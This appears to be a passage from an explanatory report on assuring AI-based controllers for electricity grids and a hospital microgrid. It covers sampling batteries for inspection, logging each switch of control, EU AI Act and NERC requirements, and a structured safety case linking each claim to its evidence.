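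An aggregator can check hashes on all 200,000 of its batteries remotely, but malicious software could report a false hash, so inspectors also need to visit a random sample. If they find no errors in 300 batteries, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the fleet has errors. They could still miss a local cluster. If 1,000 badly configured batteries share one substation, a sample of 300 from the whole fleet has a 22% chance of including none of them. Inspectors should therefore sample each region and software version separately.

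An audit shows only whether the device matches the approved settings, which may be wrong. To find such errors, engineers need a record of each switch of control, in drills and real disturbances. The record should include the trigger, the measurements before and after, the time each step took, and the software and settings versions. The controller should send a copy to separate storage, since staff may have to erase the controller to restart it, as they did at the Polish heat plant. If the model predicted that a switch would take 60 seconds and the record shows 90, engineers have to correct the model or the equipment before relying on the proof again.

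### What the law requires

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU law of that name, lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk, and the law includes electricity supply in this category. An AI that decides when to shed load would probably qualify. A scheduler that only lowers a hospital's bill is a less clear case, because the law's recitals describe safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. But a scheduler that can empty the hospital's backup battery could endanger patients, so its supplier should not assume it is exempt.

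Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback controller is a recognised way to comply but not an explicit requirement. Other articles require risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. The person overseeing the system must be able to stop it in a "safe state", which the law does not define for a power grid. Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body.

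The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. One reason was a lack of harmonised standards, which suppliers can follow to be presumed compliant. By October 2026 only one had appeared, and it covered quality management, so suppliers had no harmonised standard for testing robustness. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and it may be hard to tell whether retraining counts as such a change.

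NERC's mandatory standards apply to equipment and functions, whatever software they use, and do not appear to include any requirements written specifically for AI controllers. An AI that automatically trips generators to protect the transmission grid could count as a remedial action scheme, which owners generally have to test at least every six years. If its developers retrain it every month, it could change many times between tests. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require owners of the most important control systems to check for unauthorised configuration changes at least every 35 days. Neither rule covers how a neural network behaves outside its training data, and most home batteries and small microgrids fall outside NERC's standards.

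### A safety case for one controller

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. For the hospital's microgrid controller, it would begin by listing the site's equipment, the approved software versions and the six operating modes. It would then set out each safety claim with its evidence and the events that would make that evidence outdated.

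| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Critical loads have power for two hours after the others disconnect | A two-hour battery discharge at 0.8 MW | Battery ageing, or new equipment on the critical circuits |
| The AI cannot use the backup reserve | A proof of the charge-limit rule, and a test in which the AI orders a full discharge | Larger meter errors, or a change to the site controller |
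| The site survives an unplanned separation | Hardware-in-the-loop tests at many import levels, and live tests at a few | A new inverter, relay setting or large motor |
| The site never feeds the street while islanded | Tests of the switch, with voltage measurements on the street side | Repair or replacement of the switch |
| The fallback takes over if the AI fails | Tests that freeze the AI, cut its data and give it false readings | A new AI version, or an unexplained switch of control |
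| The installed settings match the approved ones | An on-site audit and relay tests | Any change of settings |

The claim about the AI and the reserve should cover the whole 1.64 MWh floor for AI dispatch plus an allowance for meter error.

The document should also list the risks that remain, such as a false smoke alarm shutting down the battery, and name the person who accepted each one. It should state who may approve changes, who can return control to the AI, and when the next drill is due.

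*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls for safety cases that engineers keep updating during operation. If each claim is linked to its own evidence, engineers may not need to repeat the battery discharge test when they replace the AI. The paper also warns against combining proofs, test results and field records into a single confidence score, because they depend on different assumptions.

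A safety case can become a paperwork exercise, particularly if the people writing it already believe the system is safe. A British inquiry found that this had happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, after one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The hospital should therefore give the document to an engineer who did not help design the controller, and authorise that engineer to choose one claim and test it on site.
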